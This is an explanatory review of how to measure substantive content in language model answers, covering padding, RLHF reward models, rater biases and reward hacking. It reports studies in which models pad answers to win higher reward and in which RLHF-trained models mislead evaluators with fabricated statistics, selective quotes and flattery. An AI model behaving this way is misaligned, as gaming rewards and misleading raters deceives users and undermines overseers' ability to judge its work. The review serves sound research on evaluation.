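# Measuring substantive content in language model outputs: propositional density, coherence and the problem of fluent but empty text

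## What fluent but empty text is and what a measure of it must detect

Language models sometimes write *empty answers*, which are fluent and grammatical but give the reader little or nothing specific, relevant and new. *Padding* is words within an answer that add no relevant information. An automatic test for both would be useful to developers, who train models partly on ratings of the models' answers. If raters score empty text highly, training will produce more of it. Some candidate tests come from psycholinguistics and measure how many ideas a text packs into its words (propositional density) or how well its sentences connect (coherence). Newer tests count the claims in an answer or estimate how much information it contains.

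Here are two answers to the question "Why does bread dough rise?"

- **Answer A:** "Yeast eats sugar in the dough and releases carbon dioxide, which gluten traps."
- **Answer B:** "Rising is a truly important and deeply fascinating process that clearly depends on many different and closely connected factors."

In 13 words, Answer A covers an organism, its food, the gas it gives off and the protein that holds the gas in. Answer B is 19 words long. It is grammatical, on topic and contains nothing false, but it would work equally well as an answer about inflation if only the word "Rising" were changed to "Inflation".

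Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, use "empty rhetoric" to mean fluent, superficially persuasive text that lacks substantive content. Their example is a sales line about a red car that combines "style, charm, and adventure". They list it separately from unverified claims and from true statements chosen to mislead, since a text can be empty without deceiving anyone about a fact. Human raters asked to spot these faults rarely agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Empty text is easier to produce on purpose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this with a prompt for rewriting an answer as an overview that sounds comprehensive but gives too little detail about anything, a description close to Answer B.

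### Five properties that can vary separately

Complaints about empty text tend to conflate five properties: length, density, relevance, truth and coherence. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) collected definitions of low-quality AI writing from 19 experts and coded each of the five separately, defining density as the amount of substantive content relative to the length of the text. Small changes to Answer A show that one property can change while the others stay the same or nearly the same.

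| Property changed | Variant of Answer A | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "Yeast eats sugar in the dough and releases carbon dioxide, which gluten traps. Oven heat then expands the gas and sets the loaf around the bubbles." | Twice the words, with new facts at about the same rate |
| Density | "Yeast makes a gas in the dough, and that gas makes it rise." | Still 13 words, but the sugar, the carbon dioxide and the gluten are gone |
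| Relevance | "Yeast eats sugar in the juice and releases ethyl alcohol, which wine retains." | True and just as specific, but about wine |
| Truth | "Yeast eats sugar in the dough and releases carbon monoxide, which gluten traps." | One word differs, and the gas is wrong |
| Coherence | "Gluten traps it. Yeast releases carbon dioxide. Dough contains sugar. Yeast eats it." | The same facts in reverse, with the first "it" pointing at nothing |

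Of the five rows, the coherence row is the least successful at isolating a single change. Cutting "and" and "which" also removes two stated connections between ideas, so a strict count of ideas would fall slightly too.

Fluency is a further property that guarantees none of the others. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs judges that a factually wrong sentence can be fluent if it reads smoothly, and so can a dense scientific abstract. The carbon monoxide sentence is fluent, specific and on topic, but wrong. Factual error is a different fault from emptiness and needs a different test.

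Most of these distinctions are older than language models. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) proposed that people in conversation expect one another to follow certain maxims. The maxim of Quantity is to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Quality is to be truthful and have adequate evidence, Relation is to be relevant, and Manner includes "Be brief" and "Be orderly". Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Answer B is fluent but gives none of the information required.

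Grice was unsure about the rule against saying too much, because excess information might only waste time and the maxim of relevance might already cover it. But he also thought the excess could mislead hearers, who may assume it has some point and go wrong looking for one. Padding could similarly mislead a rater who takes length as a sign of thoroughness.

The maxims also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes a speaker who must either say less than the hearer wants or say something without sufficient evidence. "I don't know why dough rises" explains nothing about bread, but it is short and honest, and a measure that pushed a model to replace it with invented detail would do harm. What counts as "new" also depends on the reader, and a baker learns nothing from Answer A. Any score that a program computes from the answer alone has to assume something about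 what the reader already knows, at least that the reader remembers the previous sentence.

### How training from ratings works

The standard name for training from ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that it has become an important tool for deploying recent machine learning systems. RLHF has three steps.

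First, raters compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this pairwise comparison remains common because it is simple and fits probability models of choice. The book also warns against treating the choices as ground truth. Raters work under instructions and time pressure, reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

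Second, developers train a *reward model*, a model that learns from these choices to give any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

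Suppose the model scores Answer B at 2.0 and Answer A at 1.2. The gap is 0.8, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose B with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or about 69%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.37 if the rater picks B and 1.17 if the rater picks A. If raters pick B in 69 comparisons out of 100, a gap of 0.8 makes the total penalty as small as it can be. That gap reflects whatever led raters to choose B, whether tone, length or real merit. Adding 10 to both scores changes no prediction because only the gap matters, so a reward of 2.0 does not represent any particular amount of quality, let alone content.

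Third, developers train the *policy*, the language model that writes the answers, to score highly with the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, for drifting away from the model as it was before this training. The policy that best meets this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. If the original model wrote A and B equally often, B's reward is 0.8 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy writes B about 3,000 times for every A, because $e^{0.8/0.1} = e^{8} \approx 2{,}981$. Actual training runs stop short of that optimum, but a mild leaning among raters can still turn into a fixed habit of the model in this way.

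Human raters are expensive, so developers often replace them with an *AI judge*, a language model that they prompt to score or compare answers. The mathematics stays the same, but according to Wang and colleagues, the reward now contains the judge's blind spots instead of the raters'. In mathematics and programming, developers can also reward a model for passing an automatic check such as a unit test, but no such check exists for a good explanation of bread dough.

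### Reward hacking

A policy engages in *reward hacking* when it earns a higher reward without doing better at what its designers meant the reward to measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a 2016 example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess closes its cameras. Goodhart's law is the general pattern that a measure stops tracking what it used to once people or programs start aiming at it.

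In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe the most common form in language models as stylistic, mainly involving length. Policies pad their answers with repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. The survey attributes this to reward models reducing many qualities to one number, which preserves easily detected traits, such as length, better than conciseness. Those traits are also easy to produce. Answer B fits this explanation well, since a model could write it without knowing anything about yeast.

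Researchers disagree on where reward hacking begins. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as hacking its reward only if it ends up with less true reward than the policy it started from. The choice of definition matters for padding. If a model earns more reward by stating the same facts in twice the words, it has hacked its reward under the broad definition used here. Under the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*, it has done so only if the extra words leave readers worse off than before, which brings back Grice's question of whether excess is harmful or just tedious.

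### What a usable measure must do

A measure of content could be used to check finished answers or as part of the reward in training. In both uses, it should fall when someone adds padding, stay level under paraphrase and be unaffected by length alone. In training, it must also keep working once a model learns to raise it. A very simple measure shows how hard these requirements are to meet. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of the mental effort that AI answers demand of users, estimates information density as the number of content words divided by the number of function words. Content words are roughly the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs; function words include "the", "and" and "which". Answer A has nine content words and four function words, for a score of 2.25. Answer B has thirteen and six, counting "many" as an adjective, for a score of 2.17, so the measure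 barely separates them. The study presents the ratio only as a proxy for lexical density and warns against reading it as a measure of accuracy or clinical informativeness.

**Padding.** Adding the sentence "Bread lovers everywhere find rising dough deeply fascinating" to Answer A should lower its score, because the sentence explains nothing about why dough rises. But all eight words are content words, so the ratio rises from 2.25 to 4.25. A count of relevant facts would do better because it would stay the same, but it still wouldn't drop as required. To detect padding, a measure has to consider content relative to length.

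Rewording an answer should change its score far less than removing its content does. "Gluten traps the carbon dioxide that yeast releases as it eats sugar in the dough" means the same as Answer A, but it has two more function words, so the ratio falls to 1.5, well below Answer B's. Because paraphrases differ slightly in length, no measure that divides by a count of words can be expected to give them all exactly the same score.

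**Length.** The two-sentence variant with the oven is twice as long as Answer A and about as dense, so it should score about the same. Dividing by length does not guarantee this. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) calculated "information density" by dividing the number of extracted keywords by the word count, but the number of keywords reached its cap in all but the shortest answers. Above that point, only the word count could change the score. The rank correlation between density and length was about −1.0, so the study did not treat the score as independent evidence. Such a measure would penalise long answers whether they were informative or padded. *MT-PingEval* (2026), which tests models in conversations where each side holds private information, separates the penalty for conversational scaffolding, such as acknowledgements and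 hedges, from the penalty for repetition across turns, because a model can be wordy and still contribute something new in every turn.

**Optimisation.** A measure can pass the first three tests on a fixed collection of answers and fail once it becomes a target. The easiest way to raise the content-word ratio is to leave out function words. "Yeast sugar dough carbon dioxide gluten" has none, so its score has no upper limit. Better measures will have less obvious weaknesses, but a policy in training tries a great many answers and learns to repeat those that score well. According to Wang and colleagues, high scores usually accompany real quality early on, until strong optimisation drives the policy towards kinds of text that the evaluator's training data hardly covered.

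This last requirement cannot be met absolutely. Skalse and colleagues call a stand-in reward "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward, and they proved that over all stochastic policies (those that choose their outputs with some randomness) this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. A content measure that gave every answer the same score would be unhackable but useless. For any other measure, researchers need to find out how far a model can be trained to raise its score before the score stops tracking content.

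## Do human raters prefer fluent, padded answers?

A model trained on ratings learns to write empty answers only if raters favour them. People who rate answers quickly tend to prefer longer, more confident and more heavily formatted ones, and they miss many factual errors. It is less clear whether they also prefer answers with little content, because most studies compared answers that differed in several ways at once.

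### The Dr Fox lecture

In the best-known experiment on fluent but empty delivery, published in 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had an actor lecture as "Dr. Myron L. Fox" on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. They hypothesized that a sufficiently impressive lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something even if its content was meaningless (Knight, *The Dr. Fox Effect*, 1977).

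Armstrong (1980) describes a lecture in which an actor delivered an hour of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant humour, followed by half an hour of discussion. Over three occasions, 55 people heard it, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and administrators. On a questionnaire they called it clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense. According to the magazine Significance, the actor had worked from a Scientific American article, so the talk probably had the vocabulary of a real one.

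A later experiment varied delivery and content separately. According to its abstract, reproduced in Discover, 207 students rated a lecture and then took a 26-item test on it. Students who saw a "seductive" (highly expressive) lecture gave higher ratings and scored better on the test. More content also improved test scores, but it improved ratings only when the delivery was dull.

This failing differs from preferring empty answers, but it could have much the same effect in training. A reward model trained on such ratings would not score a well-delivered answer any higher for having content, so the policy would gain nothing by including it.

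In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad repeated the study with the original video about four decades later. They concluded that they had ruled out "educational seduction", the idea that the lecture had fooled people into believing they had learned something. People can enjoy a talk and rate it highly without thinking it taught them anything. Any rating form that asks only which of two answers is better is ambiguous in the same way, since a rater may choose the more useful answer or the more pleasant one.

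### Confident errors in model answers

Early studies of model outputs, from 2023 and 2024, mostly tested whether style hides errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, began by collecting judgements on 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

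They then used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language, which gave them another 1,500 outputs. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive text. Cautious outputs contained fewer factual errors than ordinary outputs because they tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, but crowdworkers thought they contained more errors. Crowdworkers also underestimated the amount of repetition, a common kind of padding, in assertive or complex text.

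The correlation between assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68. Hosking and colleagues could not tell which influenced the other, since raters may also find an answer more assertive because they already think it is good.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how raters weigh factual errors against shortness and bad grammar. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, then edited the answers by hand where it had not followed instructions. One answer with "major" errors recommended treating stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mix of flute-playing and yoga. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs. A group of 20 "experts", who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but no special knowledge of the topics, judged 200 of the 5,280 pairs.

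Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Four of the twelve kinds of answer show the main pattern:

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical errors only, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

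Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, so an answer rated $d$ points above another is expected to win a fraction $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of their comparisons. By this formula, crowdworkers would choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one 58% of the time, while experts would choose the short correct one 69% of the time. The experts' ratings are noisier, because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

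These results are clearer evidence that crowdworkers check facts poorly than that they prefer padding. The coffee answer is specific, and it is bad because it is false. Both groups also preferred the long correct answers to the short correct ones by similar margins, 121 points for crowdworkers and 133 for experts, possibly because a correct answer can explain more in 100 words than in 50.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on rewards that imitate human judgement. One task was to answer a two-choice question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and did not know whether the output came from a model before or after training.

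| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general user votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's work than the original's. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

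The trained model's arguments still had plenty of content, including invented statistics, selective quotations and internally consistent reasoning for the wrong choice. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because of its fabricated figures. Evaluators looked for evidence but had no time to check it, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes. A measure that counted specific claims without verifying them would also count fabricated evidence as substance.

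### How Chatbot Arena separates style from model strength

Much of the evidence on length comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The group that ran it introduced "style control" in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = s_a - s_b + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k .$$

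Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the strengths of the two models. Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of that feature in the votes. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of lists, headers and bold elements. For each one, the method divides the difference by the sum and then normalises the result:

$$z_k=\text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{k,a}-f_{k,b}}{f_{k,a}+f_{k,b}}\right).$$

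Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Before normalisation, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. Fitting the strengths and weights together to the votes gave these weights:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
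| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Suppose two models are equally strong and their answers have the same formatting. If one answer is one unit longer on the normalised scale, the formula gives it a 56% chance of winning instead of 50%. That advantage is small in one vote, but if a reward model learned this weight, the best policy (with $\beta$ again at 0.1) would favour the longer answer by a factor of $e^{0.249/0.1}$, or about 12.

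Style control also changed the leaderboard. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The length weight is not a reliable measure of how much voters overvalue length, because it can include the effect of anything that tends to accompany length and is missing from the regression, such as useful content. The table shows this problem with lists, whose weight falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once length enters the regression. Answers with more lists are presumably longer too, so the weight on lists in the formatting-only version included some of the effect of length. The strength terms account for average differences in quality between models, but not for differences in content between one model's answers.

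LMSYS acknowledges this limit, giving the example of a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem, which could make an answer both longer and better. The regression therefore shows how votes vary with length between models of given strength, but not how people would have voted if someone had added filler to the same answer. It may also penalise a model for longer answers that are more informative.

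Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a similar preference for longer answers with newer models, among users who compared answers during their own conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users could also declare a tie. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th in the ranking. Since 88.6% of the users had a college degree, a lack of schooling does not explain the preference.

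Users also voted more often for answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a wait with more thorough work, but accepts that a factor outside the regression could explain the result. Since few people enjoy waiting, this result is a good reason not to treat the regression weights as a list of what people like. The same caution applies to Arena's later extension of style control to emotional tone, in which very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

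### Is length a bias or a sign of content?

People may prefer long answers because long answers usually contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) makes this argument about AI judges. As *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises it, an answer's chance of being preferred depends on its "desirability", which is independent of length, and its "information mass", which grows with length. Longer answers are preferred mainly because they have more information mass.

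The paper's argument is limited because it measures information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer is given the question. Repetition adds little, because readers can predict it. In an answer about why bread dough rises, a story about a baker's holiday would add a lot, because nobody could predict it from the question, but it would not help explain why dough rises. The argument therefore counts against the idea that judges reward bare repetition, but much less against the idea that they reward digressions.

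*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to mark which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then checked how well those marks matched people's votes. The score, which runs from −1 to 1, multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the two answers differ on the trait. On general arena data, structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11, giving more examples 0.10 and conciseness −0.09. Voters seem to like both length and some of the things that make answers long. The analysis tests one trait at a time, so it cannot show whether voters would still prefer verbose answers without the extra examples.

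Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, estimated the joint influence of nine features on human preference, using 5,074 pairs of long answers from a larger collection. Coherence had the largest positive weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41) and conciseness (0.17). They measured conciseness by lexical density, which is related to the content-word ratio, a measure that can be high even in padded text. Taken at face value, the weights mean that people prefer the denser, less padded of two equally complete and coherent answers.

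This is limited evidence, partly because relevance had a weight of −0.31, and it is hard to believe that people want irrelevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that the weight was negative because long-winded answers scored well on relevance but still lost. Overlap between the features could also distort the individual weights, as it did with lists and length in Chatbot Arena. In addition, about 70% of the pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where preference was measured by the difference in votes on users' comments.

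The size of the length effect also depends heavily on the data. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, people slightly favoured the longer answer, but less so when the gap exceeded 100 words. The paper suggests that very long answers in those languages may have contained gibberish. If so, raters did penalise extra words that were obviously worthless. In the dataset used in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers were barely longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters against 940. Most pairs were close in length, so the averages are weak evidence of what raters do when one answer is much longer.

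Raters probably use length as a rough guide to content. This works when writers add words only to say more, but fails once a model learns to pad its answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests this by showing people an answer beside a rewritten copy in which only the length or the vagueness has changed.

### Quick ratings and careful ones

Raters often lack the time and knowledge to judge more than style. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reports that its annotators took about two minutes per pair of answers. Most were computer science graduate students judging topics such as history and biology, and they said unfamiliar subjects made correctness hard to assess.

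For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues instead hired specialists in seven fields, who reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. The researchers compared 50 of the specialists' written justifications with 50 from crowdworkers in an earlier project. Specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Specialists based their choice on completeness in 12 justifications, and crowdworkers did so in 6.

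Crowdworkers were far more likely than specialists to cite conciseness and specific detail as reasons for their choice. They liked short, direct answers, even ones that left out something important. This counts against the theory that careless raters prefer padding, although the two groups judged different questions, and people's written justifications may not reflect what swayed them. Careful readers who want a complete answer may well choose the longer one more often.

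Direct comparisons suggest that expertise reduces the preference for length only a little. Where experts and non-experts rated the same pairs, Findeis and colleagues scored the preference for verbosity at 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert ratings, and at 0.37 for both sets of non-expert ratings. The experts in Wu and Aji's study, who also took only about two minutes per pair, still preferred long correct answers to short correct ones. They differed from crowdworkers mainly in how heavily they marked down major errors. The small effect of expertise suggests that length doesn't appeal only to inattentive raters.

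The evidence therefore supports the claim that people who rate quickly reward the signs of a substantial answer, such as length, confidence, tidy formatting and precise-looking figures, and seldom check the substance behind them. It does not support the stronger claim that raters reward emptiness itself. An empty answer can still score well if it has enough of those signs. Answer B, with its single sentence about "many different and closely connected factors", would probably lose to the explanation about yeast and gluten, but it might not if it spent five hundred confident words on those factors under bold headings.

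## How reward models and AI judges score padding and vagueness

Reward models learn from human choices, but some favour padded or vague answers that people reject when they see both versions side by side. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* provides the most direct evidence. It compares how people and models judged the same pairs of answers, with each pair differing mainly in one feature.

### Rewriting an answer twice to isolate one feature

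The study covers five features: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and vagueness (many broad statements in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. People and models compared the two rewritten versions without seeing the original. Rewriting also changes other things, such as smoothing the tone or dropping a detail, so comparing the exaggerated version with the original would mix the effects of those changes with the effect of the feature.

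Suppose GPT-4o is told to make Answer A, about yeast and gluten, more general. It might produce something like Answer B. If it is then told to make Answer B precise, it would have to add the detail about yeast from its own knowledge, because Answer B never mentions it. The instruction to be precise also specifies roughly the same length as the vague version, so a preference for vague answers should not simply be a preference for longer ones.

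Let $\Delta s_i$ be the score that a model gives the exaggerated version in pair $i$, minus the score it gives the other version. *Skew* is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated version. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the model disagrees with most of the human raters:

$$\text{Skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}(\Delta s_i>0),\qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,\mathbb{I}(\Delta s_i>0)-h_i\right|.$$

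Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is 1 if most raters preferred the exaggerated version and 0 otherwise. A model can have the same skew as the raters and still disagree with them on individual pairs. For example, if the model and the raters each choose the exaggerated version in half the pairs, their skews are equal even if they chose it in opposite halves.

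Each feature had 100 pairs, and three people judged each pair. For four of the features, the judges were paid participants recruited through Prolific, who had to justify every choice in writing. The vagueness pairs mostly concerned research on language technology, so three of the researchers judged those themselves. The models were four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset, and three AI judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

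### People rejected much of what the models preferred

The reward models conflicted with the human majority in an average of 39.4% of pairs across the five features, and in over 50% for vagueness and jargon. They chose the jargon-laden version in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. Unrelated choices made at those rates would conflict in about 49% of pairs, so the reward models agreed with people on jargon no better than chance.

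The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people only 33.7%. This is more direct evidence about padding than the regressions on Chatbot Arena votes, because GPT-4o was told to lengthen the answers and change nothing else. People usually preferred the shorter version, which suggests that in ordinary comparisons they choose long answers partly for what the extra words contain. However, the participants had to justify their choices, so they probably read more carefully than raters in a hurry. The longer versions were not always pure padding either. In the paper's sample pair, about the benefits of exercise, the longer answer also mentions jogging, a figure of 30 minutes a day and a stress hormone.

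The reward models favoured the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. The AI judges also differed most from people on length and vagueness. This is close to a direct test of whether models favour empty answers, but differences in structure may confound it. In the paper's printed example, the vague answer is a series of labelled points such as "Data Utilization", while the specific answer is prose. The same reward models favoured the more structured version in 89.5% of the structure pairs, so part of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for labelled points. Another weakness is that the human verdicts on vagueness come from researchers who knew what the study was testing.

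The models and people disagreed least about structure because people liked it too. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. The AI judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The researchers also correlated the size of each feature's difference within a pair, such as the difference in token count, with the choice between the two answers. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices, but the change of sign matters more, because it means that on average people mildly disliked the exaggerated features while reward models scored them higher. A policy that exaggerated them could therefore earn more reward while making its answers slightly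 worse for readers, which would count as reward hacking even under the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

### The training data explains only some of this

To find the cause, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. Humans chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer in a pair was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

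These leanings are mild, but a reward model can turn them into consistent preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a choice rate of 54.4% corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.544/0.456)$, or about 0.18. A model that learned to add 0.18 for jargon would score the jargon-laden version higher whenever the two answers were otherwise equal. The leanings need not reflect a liking for jargon or lists. In ordinary data, an answer with a list may also be better organised, and the reward model then learns to reward the list instead of the organisation.

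This explanation works less well for vagueness. According to the paper, human choices in the training data were related to vagueness in much the same way as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly preferred the specific answer. A reward model that learned this relationship should give vague answers lower scores. Vague answers may score well because they touch on more topics or contain more labelled points, but the study does not separate these possibilities.

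### Training the preferences out

The researchers then tried to repair the reward models with new training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature and had GPT-4o exaggerate that feature in the rejected answer, keeping the chosen answer labeled as better. They made 500 to 1,000 of these examples for each feature, and for structure and jargon they added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

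| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The gains on vagueness and jargon are clear. On length, the repaired models chose the longer version less often, but their agreement with people hardly improved. They seem to have learned to penalize length in general, not to recognize when extra words are useful.

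After the repair, the reward models disagreed with people on 44.4% of pairs for sycophancy, up from 40.6%, and on 17.3% for structure, up from 12.6%, although both changes are within the margin of error. Before the repair, the models' preference for structure was about as strong as people's and their preference for sycophancy was slightly weaker, so reducing both went too far. The method lowers a preference whether or not it was mistaken, so developers need human judgements on a feature before they train against it.

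A repair that addressed length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the skew for jargon to about 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%. It reduced the skew for length only to 45.2%, well above the human figure of 33.7%. These results may overstate the repair's effect, because GPT-4o wrote the exaggerated answers for both the repair and the test. The researchers also did not train a policy on the repaired reward models, so it is unknown whether a policy would find another way to inflate its score. Other repairs penalise length directly or remove a bias from the reward model's internal representations.

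### Empty rhetoric after training for satisfaction

Liang and colleagues studied the policy instead of the reward model. They compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with versions trained with RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, marked which answers contained empty rhetoric.

Empty rhetoric became more frequent on all three benchmarks. It rose by 39.8% on Marketplace (shopping conversations), by about 9.4% on BullshitEval (2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant), and by about 6.1% on a set of political questions. The rise may have been largest on Marketplace because the models and the Marketplace data came from the same earlier project.

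It is unclear whether these are relative increases or percentage points, because the text doesn't give the rates before and after training. The satisfaction figure is ambiguous in the same way. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top rating of 5, "a 48% increase from the baseline". The share before training was about a third if that means percentage points, but over half if it means a relative increase. Liang and colleagues don't say whether the "evaluators" who gave the ratings were people or a model.

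The judge was only moderately reliable on this fault. In 30 scenarios, it agreed with the majority of ten human raters 70% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though it always matched the majority when at least 80% of the raters agreed. The categories also overlap. In one example of empty rhetoric, the model's output promised "deeper blacks" and "more vibrant colors" from televisions, although the model had no information about their panel type. This could equally be classed as an unverified claim, a fault that rose by 55.6% on the same benchmark.

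In a regression on the quality of shoppers' final choices, empty rhetoric had no meaningful effect before training, and this did not change significantly afterwards. Paltering, or using true statements to mislead, was harmful before training and nearly twice as harmful afterwards. The experiment shows that training for satisfaction can make a model's answers emptier, but most of the harm came from answers that steered shoppers towards the wrong product.

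### Do AI judges like length, or what length contains?

Developers often use AI judges to rank models, which makes a judge's preference for length easy to exploit. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

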